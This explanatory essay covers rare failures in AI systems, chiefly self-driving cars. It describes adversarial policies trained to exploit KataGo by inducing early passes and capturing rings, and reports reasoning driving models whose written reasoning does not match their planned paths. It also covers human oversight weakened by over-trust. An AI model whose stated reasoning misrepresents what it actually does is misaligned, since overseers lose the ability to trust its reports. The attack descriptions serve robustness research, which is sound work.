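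Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could see the KataGo network's output for any position, but not its weights. It soon learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The opponent won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search.

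The researchers wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result. The opponent then lost all 1,000 games. The rule seems to have weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched program won about 46% of its games against the unpatched one.

The researchers then trained an opponent against the patched version, and it found a different weakness. It let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 95.7% of games. The opponent otherwise plays so poorly that human amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games.

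KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. After several months, the old opponent won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs in more depth. The first was the developer's own, which by then included another year of training KataGo on a growing collection of ring positions. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. The third repair changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board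 by combining information from small neighbourhoods. The developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule that fails on large rings, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

| Program after repair | New attack's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
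| KataGo, May 2024, with more positions added | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, against the ninth attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Same program and attacker, with more search | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All the attacks in the table use rings. To a person, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to deal with, but training the network on one did not reliably prepare it for the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which the December 2023 program gives away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

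The repairs did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plain-language account, reports that the 65% win rate against the December 2023 program fell to 27% when the program searched 16 times more. At 4,096 visits, the original ring attack had beaten an unrepaired KataGo 97% of the time, but a separately trained attacker almost never beat the nine-round program.

A later result on network design is more encouraging. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers on 24 existing attack games supplied by Wang and colleagues. The attack's chance of success was 23.9%, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network. But Tseng and colleagues had already shown that a program can resist an old attack and lose to a new one. KataGo itself has since gained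 a transformer design, according to *Transformers are here: better analysis for everyone*, a post from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. The post reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but this doesn't show that KataGo can withstand an opponent trained to beat it.

### An opponent who searches and a road that doesn't

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes these rings as "normally very rare", but the attacker forms them on purpose in game after game. Nobody directs ordinary traffic to exploit a car's weaknesses, so a weakness matters only as often as the situation that exposes it arises by chance.

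A partial repair helps much more when failures arise by chance than when an opponent seeks them out. Suppose retraining fixes 90% of the ways a certain failure can occur, weighted by how often they come up. On the road, the failure becomes ten times rarer. But a Go opponent can learn to steer every game into the remaining 10%, so its win rate may hardly fall. The win rates in the table show that some of the weakness remains, but not how much. Measuring that would require testing the repaired programs on rings from ordinary games.

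Go is therefore too harsh a test in one respect but too easy in others. Its rules never change, both players see the whole board, and the researchers could generate many examples of the failure. Engineers of self-driving cars have none of these advantages. Some people will also look for weaknesses in the cars, if only as a prank. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) set software attackers against software defenders of a simulated self-driving car. New attacks beat earlier defences, the defenders then partly recovered, and some failures persisted throughout. In finance and war, opponents routinely search for weaknesses.

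### The argument for incremental tuning

The case for repairing failures one at a time needs all of the following premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. *Developers can find the serious failures.* KataGo came out in 2019 and had many users, including professionals, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before they did. Ordinary use did little to expose the problem, while a deliberate search found it with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This supports the premise for companies that search hard and weakens it for those that wait for reports.

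2. *They can identify the cause.* The convolutional design was a reasonable suspect, and it came from the person who knew the program best. The transformer result counts against it as the main cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play, but they have not confirmed this. Meteor's proposed causes would support the premise if they passed a stricter test.

3. *A repair also covers cases that nobody trained on.* The Go experiments weaken this premise most, because the repairs failed on close relatives of the cases used in training. There is some support from simulated driving. In *VCAT* (2024), a car trained against a wide range of attacks also withstood most attacks from a different method, whereas training against narrower attacks carried over less well.

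4. *Repairs last and do not break anything else.* This premise has the best support. After nine rounds, KataGo still beat all the earlier attackers it had trained against, which Tseng and colleagues put down to its training data still including games from every round. The condition is important, because a company must keep retraining on old failures as their number grows.

5. *The remaining risk becomes small enough.* In Go, repairs raised the cost of a successful attack but did not make attacks impossible. On the road, if the fourth premise holds but the third does not, a car will rarely repeat an old mistake but will keep making new ones at nearly the same rate, which is the heavy-tail ceiling again.

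## The argument that rare exceptions need general intelligence

Fixes to KataGo did not reliably carry over to similar positions. Critics of self-driving cars have long expected the same problem on the road. Some also argue that only a system with something like human understanding could be reliable enough.

### The argument and its proponents

The argument has four premises:

1. New kinds of exception never run out, so no training set will cover them all.
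2. People handle new exceptions with common sense and by reasoning about causes.
3. Software trained on examples matches patterns and lacks these abilities.
4. Nothing else would make a system reliable enough.

The fourth premise often goes unstated. Without it, the other three show only that a pattern-matcher will keep encountering exceptions that a person would handle better. The pattern-matcher might still be safe enough if those exceptions were rare, or if it could stop safely when it encountered one.

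The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus set out the first three premises in a 2016 interview, which he quotes in his August 2023 essay *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*. He said that self-driving cars did very well in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain or anything they had not seen before. A person who comes across a parade may know little about parades but can see a lot of people and decide to stop and wait. A car might not recognise the crowd, because a crowd looks unlike the individual people in the car's data.

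Marcus wrote the 2023 essay just after California's regulator allowed Waymo and Cruise to run robotaxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. Within days, one driverless car got stuck in wet concrete and ten others stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. He warns that automated doctors will also face an endless supply of edge cases.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related argument in *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017), with examples from his neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its one-way streets are too narrow to pass a stopped vehicle, so a driver has to decide whether to sound the horn. A gentle toot works on someone who is texting, but it makes no difference to a delivery driver and is rude to someone helping a frail person out of a car. One morning, Brooks found roadworks blocking the only legal way out of his street and had to drive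 the wrong way down a one-way street. Empty robotaxis in that position would have to decide whether to break the law or wait. Brooks suspected that people would eventually want cars "as intelligent as a human".

More recent versions of this argument come from inside the industry. In 2026, Koopman told the story of a dog on a leash too thin to see. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew in February 2026 that collecting edge cases is like a game of Pokémon, and that it doesn't work very well because new situations keep appearing. He said a 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons has an advantage over the machine because the teenager can reason through something new.

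None of these four quite concludes that handling rare exceptions requires general intelligence. Marcus calls for new methods but does not say that they must amount to general intelligence, and he is content to fly on an aeroplane with both an autopilot and a human crew. Brooks expected driverless cars to arrive within many readers' lifetimes. When readers suggested that people in a control centre could take over in difficult situations, he agreed that this would probably be part of the solution. Koopman relies on fallbacks, and Olson thinks that newer AI can supply the reasoning. A reader of Brooks's post stated the conclusion most plainly, commenting that driving is an activity for artificial general intelligence.

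### Which exceptions matter?

The first premise is probably true, but it doesn't establish how much harm the remaining exceptions do. A reader called Brad raised this in reply to Brooks in 2017. He expected simulation to make troublesome situations steadily rarer, perhaps until progress levelled off, and said the only question was when they would be rare enough for companies to deploy the cars. Such a levelling off would be the heavy-tail ceiling again, but the failure rate at that ceiling might be acceptable.

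Ordinary development can deal with some exceptions. Marcus acknowledged in 2023 that snow and rain had become less of a problem since his interview. Other exceptions have little to do with understanding. Common sense might have kept a car out of wet concrete, but the ten stalled cars had lost their connection, and a better network or fallback would have helped them more. Waymo's cars have had trouble with school buses, which, as Tech Brew points out, drivers encounter all the time. A car could reason well about disco balls in the street and still make mistakes around school buses.

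### How well do people handle exceptions?

Brad wrote to Brooks, "Humans fail at strange road situations all the time, and we deploy them." How often they fail matters, and Alyssa Vance (2022) roughly estimated this in *Humans are very reliable agents*. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, people make about one fatal mistake in ten billion decisions. One of the more reliable language models of the time, built specifically to avoid bad outputs, failed about three times in 100,000.

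Readers objected that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. Someone who drifts out of a lane can usually steer back a second later. If only one decision per mile could be fatal, the figure would be one fatal error in 100 million decisions. The number of decisions counted per mile doesn't affect a comparison between a self-driving car and a human driver over the same miles, so deaths per mile is the better measure.

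Other readers pointed out that much of this reliability comes from outside the person. Surgery became far less deadly because people developed better tools, procedures and training. Road engineers have spent a century making human mistakes less likely and less harmful. Nobody designed the roads around a machine's mistakes, which helps explain why a machine can look worse than a person on the same road.

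The traffic death rate limits how badly people can be handling exceptions. Suppose a driver meets a strange situation once every 10,000 miles, or about once a year. If one in 10,000 of these situations ended in a death, they would account for every traffic death in the country. Many deaths have familiar causes such as alcohol and speeding, so the real proportion must be lower. But this is weak evidence of skill, because most strange situations would end harmlessly whatever the driver did. Famous successes, such as Stanislav Petrov's judgement in 1983 that a Soviet warning of incoming missiles was false, don't show how often people handle exceptions well.

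Olson's example of a 16-year-old better supports the opposing view. New teenage drivers have enough common sense to deal with a disco ball, yet they crash far more often per mile than experienced drivers. They become safer largely through practice in many ordinary situations. Common sense may be necessary for handling some exceptions, but it is not enough for driving reliably.

### What "general intelligence" could mean here

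In the examples above, general intelligence could mean at least three different abilities:

- *Transfer* is doing well in a new kind of situation after learning from other kinds.
- *Causal reasoning* is working out what would happen if one acted, or what unseen thing explains the scene. Koopman slowed down without knowing why, but a person could infer a leash from the way the dog was straining.
- *Knowing one's limits* is noticing that one does not understand the situation.

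Marcus's parade example mostly requires the last of these. His sensible driver stops and waits, and a car that stopped whenever it could not interpret a crowd would do the same. Wet concrete is harder because it can look like an ordinary road. A car that cannot recognize it may not detect a problem, so it would need to infer the danger from cones or workers. In Brooks's blocked street, the problem is easy to detect and stopping is safe, but to finish the trip the car has to work out which rule to break, or ask someone.

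A system can have one of these abilities without the others. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could answer questions about a wide range of pictures but could not detect its own errors. A lift door that reopens when anything blocks it can handle feet, dogs and umbrellas without any understanding of them, because reopening is nearly always safe. A car on a motorway has no equally safe default, since stopping in a fast lane creates a new danger.

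The argument is therefore strongest where a system cannot easily detect situations it can't handle, or where stopping is dangerous. Elsewhere, the much simpler ability to detect such situations and stop may be enough.

### Driving models that reason

The third premise was easier to defend when Marcus and Brooks first wrote. Developers have since built driving software on large language models and on vision-language models, which process images as well as text. These models have learned from a huge range of material, and many write out their reasoning before they act.

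In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (March 2026), Yu, Sun and colleagues argue that handling rare situations depends mainly on better reasoning, and that more data will not be enough. A car that reasons could see a ball roll into the road and slow down because a child may follow. If a police officer signals "stop" while the traffic light is green, the car could work out that the officer has priority.

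These examples show what reasoning could do, but not that a car needs general intelligence to do it. An engineer could write a rule that an officer's signals override a traffic light. The difficult part is recognising an officer in an unfamiliar raincoat, or realising that the gesture is meant for a different car. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge serious obstacles to using large models, which take too long for decisions that a car must make in milliseconds and can invent objects, such as a traffic light on an open road. The models may also produce physically impossible plans, such as taking a sharp turn too fast on a slippery surface.

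*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* provides a more direct test and introduces the KITScenes LongTail dataset. Over two years, researchers recorded 1,000 scenes in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. Each scene lasts nine seconds and includes an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right". The scenes include road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and fast overtaking.

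The researchers gave ten reasoning models the first four seconds of each driving scene and had them plan the next five. Software then compared the steering and acceleration described in each model's written reasoning with the path it planned, separately for the first three seconds and the last two. At least one of these four actions did not match in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. For example, a model might write that it will slow down and steer left around a closed lane, then plan to go straight at the same speed.

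That range slightly overstates the mismatch, because a scene counts as a mismatch if even one of its four actions is wrong. OneVL, a model built for driving, matched 77% of individual actions but matched all four in only 39% of scenes.

To find out which was right, the researchers extracted the actions from the written reasoning and simulated them with a simple model of a car's motion. They scored both versions from 0 to 10. A path like the expert driver's scored 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, a reasonable manoeuvre that ignored the instruction up to 4, and a crash 0.

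| Model | Scenes where all actions matched | Score for planned path | Score when following the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 |
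| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

Following the reasoning improved the scores of eight models, though GPT-5.6 Luna's gain is too small to mean much. When the two versions of AutoVLA's answer received different scores, the one that followed the reasoning scored higher 86% of the time. The researchers describe the typical model as a good planner with a bad decoder, the part that turns a plan into a path. If they are right, these models already reason better than they drive, and engineers need to connect the reasoning to the steering.

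Some of the gain may have another explanation. The researchers tuned their motion model on other scenes from the same dataset, while the ten models had not trained on that dataset. Some of the smaller models, including Molmo2-ER, which gained the most, also tended to copy the car's past path instead of planning a new one. A well-tuned controller would improve on such paths even if the reasoning behind it were mediocre.

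The two best planners, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, were the exceptions and did worse when they followed their written reasoning. No other model following its own reasoning matched Alpamayo 2's original score. Both Alpamayo models did slightly better when the researchers hid the reasoning from the part of the model that plans the path. Even nonsensical reasoning reduced their scores only moderately.

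The paper also found that reasoning models handle unusual scenes better than driving models that do not reason. Three of the four driving-specific reasoning models scored higher than all three older models, while the fourth, AutoVLA, scored lower than two of them. But since hiding or removing the written reasoning made little difference, the advantage probably came from something else, such as more data, a larger model or what the model learned while training on written explanations. The models may also reason without writing it down, which the researchers acknowledge their measure cannot detect.

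The test has other limits. Other vehicles did not react to the model's plan, and the general-purpose models saw only one front-camera image, while the driving-specific models had all the cameras. The scores also leave a lot of room for improvement, since both Alpamayo models had a median of 3.5, the default score for a path that resembles none of the reference paths. An average score doesn't show how often a plan would have ended in a crash, which someone deciding whether to ride in the car would want to know.

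The results are evidence against the general-intelligence argument's claim that trained software has no useful common sense. They also show that a system that can put common sense into words will not necessarily act on it.

### Waymo's answer

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, that gives the driving system hints in situations far outside its usual data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. The model is too slow to control the car and does not judge space well enough on its own, so faster software does the driving. A separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo still finds failures, retrains and tests in simulation.

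In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that even models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate, and a car on the road can't start over when that happens. Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering, and found that they did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Buteau's *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov* summarises a similar point from Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, that each AI breakthrough makes early demonstrations easier, but the long tail of rare cases still needs step-by-step work.

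Waymo has more relevant experience than almost anyone, but it also has a reason to claim that there is no shortcut, since that would mean newer rivals such as Tesla and Wayve can't easily catch up. Neither the post nor the interview gives failure rates for the end-to-end systems that Waymo rejected, so outsiders cannot judge how far short they fell or whether a newer model would do better.

Waymo's safety record is stronger evidence against the fourth premise than its opinion is. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company's cars have more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. If the comparison holds up, a system far short of human general intelligence can drive more safely than people overall.

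A self-driving car could have fewer serious crashes than people overall while handling exceptions worse. Suppose that people have ten serious crashes over some distance, nine in ordinary situations and one in a strange situation. A car that prevents 95% of the ordinary crashes but has three times as many in strange situations would have about 3.5 crashes, which is still a large improvement. This becomes harder as the car's total falls. If the car had only one crash over the same distance, it could not have more crashes in strange situations than people do.

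Marcus has a good reply to this use of the record. He pointed out in 2023 that every self-driving vehicle on public roads had a person on board or someone who could help remotely. The software and those people therefore produced the record together, and the people may be supplying the general intelligence. Even if they are, the conclusion would still be false as stated, because the general intelligence would not have to be in the car.

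### Are more general models more reliable?

Even if a car needs broad knowledge, a model with more knowledge might still make too many mistakes. The best measurements of this come from outside driving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them software tasks and measures how long each task takes a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

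METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more, meaning that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, from Blockchain.News, reports that its 80% horizon was just over three hours. The model can therefore complete some tasks that take a person a full day and still fail about one in five of those that take a morning.

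METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer:

odds of success = (H / t)^β

Here, H is the 50% horizon, t is task length, and β measures how sharply success drops off as tasks get longer. With H at 16 hours and odds of success of 4 to 1 on three-hour tasks, β is about 0.83. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of about four minutes, and 99.9% on tasks of about 14 seconds.

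Those last two figures are unreliable. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Shortening a task within that range may therefore do little to prevent failure. The 16-hour figure is also uncertain. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR warns that the results have become more sensitive to analytical choices as models succeed at most of the available tasks.

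More capable models have become more reliable on tasks of the same length, despite the gap between the two horizons. GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded about half the time on tasks of two hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was succeeding about 80% of the time on three-hour tasks.

Not all the failures are random, either. METR runs each task six times. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Developers can reproduce and study the consistent failures. The mixed results are a problem for anyone who wants to approve a system after a successful test, because the same model may fail the same task on another run.

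Results from real work are less impressive than benchmark results. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the company's agents completed 46% of research assignments of two to four hours without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They completed 79% of assignments that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users. Work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real task OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% success has grown far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest.

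METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly on tasks where software can check the answer but remained weaker where success depends on judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

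This probably matters for rare exceptions. Developers can automatically reward a model for solving a coding problem or avoiding a crash in simulation, but it is much harder to score whether a car was right to drive the wrong way down Brooks's street. Still, none of these tests involves driving, and a high failure rate in software research can't be converted into crashes per mile.

### The cost of each nine

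Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each additional nine means a tenth as many failures. Vance wrote that each one typically takes "another unit of engineering effort". Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, has also said that each nine takes about as much work as the last.

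If they are right, a system that works nine times in ten is much further from finished than it looks. For a product that needs eight nines, reaching 90% reliability would be only an eighth of the work. Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, an automated summary of an interview, reports Dolgov as saying that a working demonstration is at best 1% of the work and that reaching the many nines of a real product takes about 15 years. That would mean later nines take more work than the first.

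There is reason to expect this if engineers rely only on more data. Failures that are ten times rarer take ten times as many miles to find, and under Mobileye's formula each nine could require ten billion times as much data. It is therefore already optimistic to assume that each nine takes the same amount of work. For that to hold, engineers would need ways to learn more from each failure, such as targeted simulation, or to cover many cases with one repair.

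General models could be one such method. In METR's formula, raising the odds of success tenfold on a task of fixed length takes a 16-fold increase in the 50% horizon, or four doublings, if β stays the same. If the horizon doubles every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, models would gain another nine of reliability about every 16 months. Going from 80% to 99.99% on a three-hour task would take about four and a half years.

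That would be faster than Waymo's 15 years, and engineers would not have to fix each failure separately. But the estimate assumes the curve holds far above the success rates METR reports, and that faulty plans become rarer at the same pace as failed coding tasks. If a few kinds of exception remain difficult no matter how capable the model becomes, its success rate will level off before it reaches the later nines.

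## Stopping or asking a person when the system is unsure

Besides repairing rare failures one by one or building a system with general intelligence, developers can make the system stop or ask a person when it is unsure. A car can pull over, and software that reads scans can leave a difficult scan for a doctor. The system only has to recognise an exception, which is often easier than handling it. An office worker who can't translate a letter can still tell that it is in a language she doesn't know.

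### Answering only above a threshold

The basic method is selective prediction. For each case x, the software computes a confidence score c(x) and answers only if

c(x) ≥ t

where t is a threshold that engineers choose. Below t, the software stops or passes the case to a person. A higher threshold prevents more errors but also refers more cases that the software would have got right. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Chow formalised this trade-off in 1970. If a referral always leads to the right answer, the cheapest rule is to refer a case whenever

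chance of a wrong answer > cost of a referral / cost of an error

If a mistake is 10,000 times as bad as a referral, the software should refer any case with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of error to a person. High stakes therefore require a very precise confidence score. This rule would not work with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because its confidence scores were close to 100% even where it was often wrong.

Suppose that, without a fallback, a system handles 1,000,000 cases and gets only the 1,000 hard ones wrong. With a threshold, it refers the cases it recognises as hard to a person, but it also refers 5% of the easy cases by mistake. The table compares a system that recognises 99% of the hard cases with one that recognises 60%.

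| | Recognises 99% | Recognises 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases referred | 990 | 600 |
| Hard cases answered wrongly | 10 | 400 |
| Easy cases wrongly referred | 49,950 | 49,950 |
| Easy cases referred per hard case | 50 | 83 |

The better detector leaves one-fortieth as many failures, although neither system can solve any hard cases. But about 98% of the cases it refers are easy ones that needed no help. The engineers could lower the threshold so that people have fewer cases to review, but the system would then answer more of the hard cases itself.

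Some methods come with a guarantee. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes one by Geifman and El-Yaniv that uses test data to pick a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among answered cases below a chosen limit. The guarantee applies only to cases like those in the test data, and it covers only the average error rate, which can hide rare failures. In the example, the system would meet a limit of two errors per 1,000 answers even if it recognised none of the hard cases.

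### Why confidence fails on unfamiliar cases

The confidence score usually comes from the same learned features as the answer, so something unfamiliar that distorts those features can make both wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on satellite images with simulated cloud added. Under the heaviest cloud, the models got only 15% of the images right on average but were still confident enough to answer nearly all of them. Two common remedies did not fix this. A third roughly halved the mismatch between confidence and accuracy under severe cloud, but tripled it on clear images.

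*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports a similar pattern for selective prediction in general. As the data moved further from the training data, the models became less reliable at selecting the easy cases to answer.

Engineers can add a separate detector that measures how unusual an input is. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 such methods on a strong image classifier, setting each to refer 5% of familiar images by mistake. On photographs of plants outside the classifier's categories, the best method missed 1.2%, close to the better detector in the example. On a collection of species photographs, the best method missed 40.2%, close to the worse detector, though this collection probably includes some images that do belong to familiar categories. The best method missed 65% of a third set, which would leave 650 failures in the example. This set contained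 655 images that people had originally mistaken for familiar categories, many of them close relatives such as a different breed of animal. All these results are optimistic, because the researchers picked the best method for each collection after seeing the scores, whereas a company would have to choose one in advance.

Another technique compares each image with the names of things outside the classifier's categories. The best system still missed 51% of the 655 images when a language model suggested the names, but only 6% when it was given the correct names. It could evidently tell most of the images apart from familiar ones, but it needed the correct names to do so, and nobody can supply those for objects they haven't anticipated.

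This also makes detectors hard to test. Engineers can hold back some unusual cases from training and check whether the detector flags them. As the National Academies point out, the result is valid only if future unusual cases resemble the ones in the test, and nobody can check that before the system is in use.

### Koopman's four conditions

Robotaxi companies still employ remote workers to help cars through difficult situations, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Koopman lists four conditions that such help must meet to be safe.

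The car has to ask for help in time. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on software trained by trial and error, found that some detectors were good at telling normal situations from abnormal ones but took too long to cross their alarm threshold. If a car needed to brake two seconds before the alarm, the alarm may be useless.

The helper then has to understand the scene, and the live picture may not be enough. Someone lying in the road may have tripped, or the car may have hit them. The car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or there may be something under its tyres. The helper might need to watch a recording of the last few minutes before answering.

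The helper also needs time and the means to act. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene could take tens of seconds or longer. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 280 metres in 20 seconds, so remote help cannot replace emergency braking. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), Koopman says the car should reduce the risk before calling for help and must stay safe even if the connection fails. A helper who understands the problem may still be unable to solve it, for example if company policy forbids moving the car remotely.

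Finally, asking a person only works if the person answers correctly. If a car cannot tell whether a traffic light is red and the person wrongly says it is green, the car has no independent way to catch the mistake. A remote assistant's wrong answer about a school bus led to one such error in Austin, Texas.

Help works only if all four of these conditions hold, so each must hold almost every time. If each held in 95% of hard cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 81%. For all four to hold in 99% of hard cases, each would have to hold in about 99.75%.

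Koopman says every self-driving incident in the news is a failure of one of the four. This is too broad, since a company can't prevent every crash that another driver causes. It is also partly true by definition, because any mistake the car makes without calling for help counts as a failure to ask. The list is more useful for finding which part of the process needs work. For example, hiring better helpers won't prevent failures in which the car never calls them.

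### The weaknesses of human backup

A person can back up a machine by watching it continuously or by stepping in when it alerts them. Continuous watching is difficult when the machine rarely fails. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary on vigilance research, cites studies in which, within ten minutes, even highly trained lifeguards became significantly worse at spotting drowning swimmers. Some researchers suspect that artificial laboratory tasks cause much of the decline found in vigilance research. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* discusses that objection but cites studies of automated driving in which people also became worse at detecting critical events over time.

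Better automation can make the problem worse. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a meta-analysis of the lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. As machines did more of a task, routine performance improved and people had less to do, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse when they had to take over.

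People who help only when the system calls them don't have to monitor it continuously. They may still become inattentive if most calls are unnecessary, and in the worked example they would see 50 to 83 easy cases for every hard one.

People also trust machines too much. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They told the physicians that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. During the study, its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and zero over four blocks of ten recordings.

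The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block the AI's advice was always wrong, but the physicians still followed it in 42% of cases. After the experiment, only 12.5% reported noticing the AI's decline without a prompt, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

Half the physicians had to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. This is often proposed as a way to reduce over-trust, but it did not help. In the last block, this group got 52% right after seeing the advice, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Over the experiment, the physicians who judged first became less confident in their initial judgements, even though these had not become less accurate, and they often changed correct answers to wrong ones.

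The study has limits. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and they had only the recordings and a few details about each patient. In the last block, the sound and image also came from different recordings, which may have confused people for reasons unrelated to trust. But experienced specialists make similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% in the least experienced group and from 82.3% to 45.5% in the most experienced.

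Over-trust is most dangerous when a person checks answers the system has already given. If the system refers a case without suggesting an answer, the person has less to defer to. However, this does not help with the 400 hard cases in the example that the weaker system answers confidently. If a second person checks those answers, they may miss many of the errors because they trust the system too much.

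It is less clear whether people lose skills by relying on AI. Sánchez reports a study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. Something else that changed in the meantime may have caused the drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. Without AI, the doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 29.7% of procedures before they used it and in 30.0% after they stopped. This is reassuring about short periods of use, but each doctor typically performed only about 100 procedures with the AI, so the study doesn't rule out a loss of skill over several years.

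There may also be too few helpers. Koopman explains in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that companies save money when one remote worker can oversee several vehicles. This works if the cars ask for help at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 cars each call once an hour and each call takes two minutes. About 33 helpers would be busy on average, so the company employs 50. If a power cut then switched off the traffic lights and 300 cars called at once, the last would wait ten minutes, even if no other calls came in. Such correlated failures, in which one cause affects many systems, can overwhelm a service that has enough helpers on an average day.

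### When fallback is not available

Asking a person works only if

time to notice + time to reach a helper + time to understand and act < time until harm

A safe stop helps by giving a person more time to respond. A parked car can often wait several minutes, while a car approaching a junction may have two seconds. The fallback must also be less dangerous than carrying on, and the system must be able to carry it out in its current condition, so a car cannot rely on stopping if its brakes have failed.

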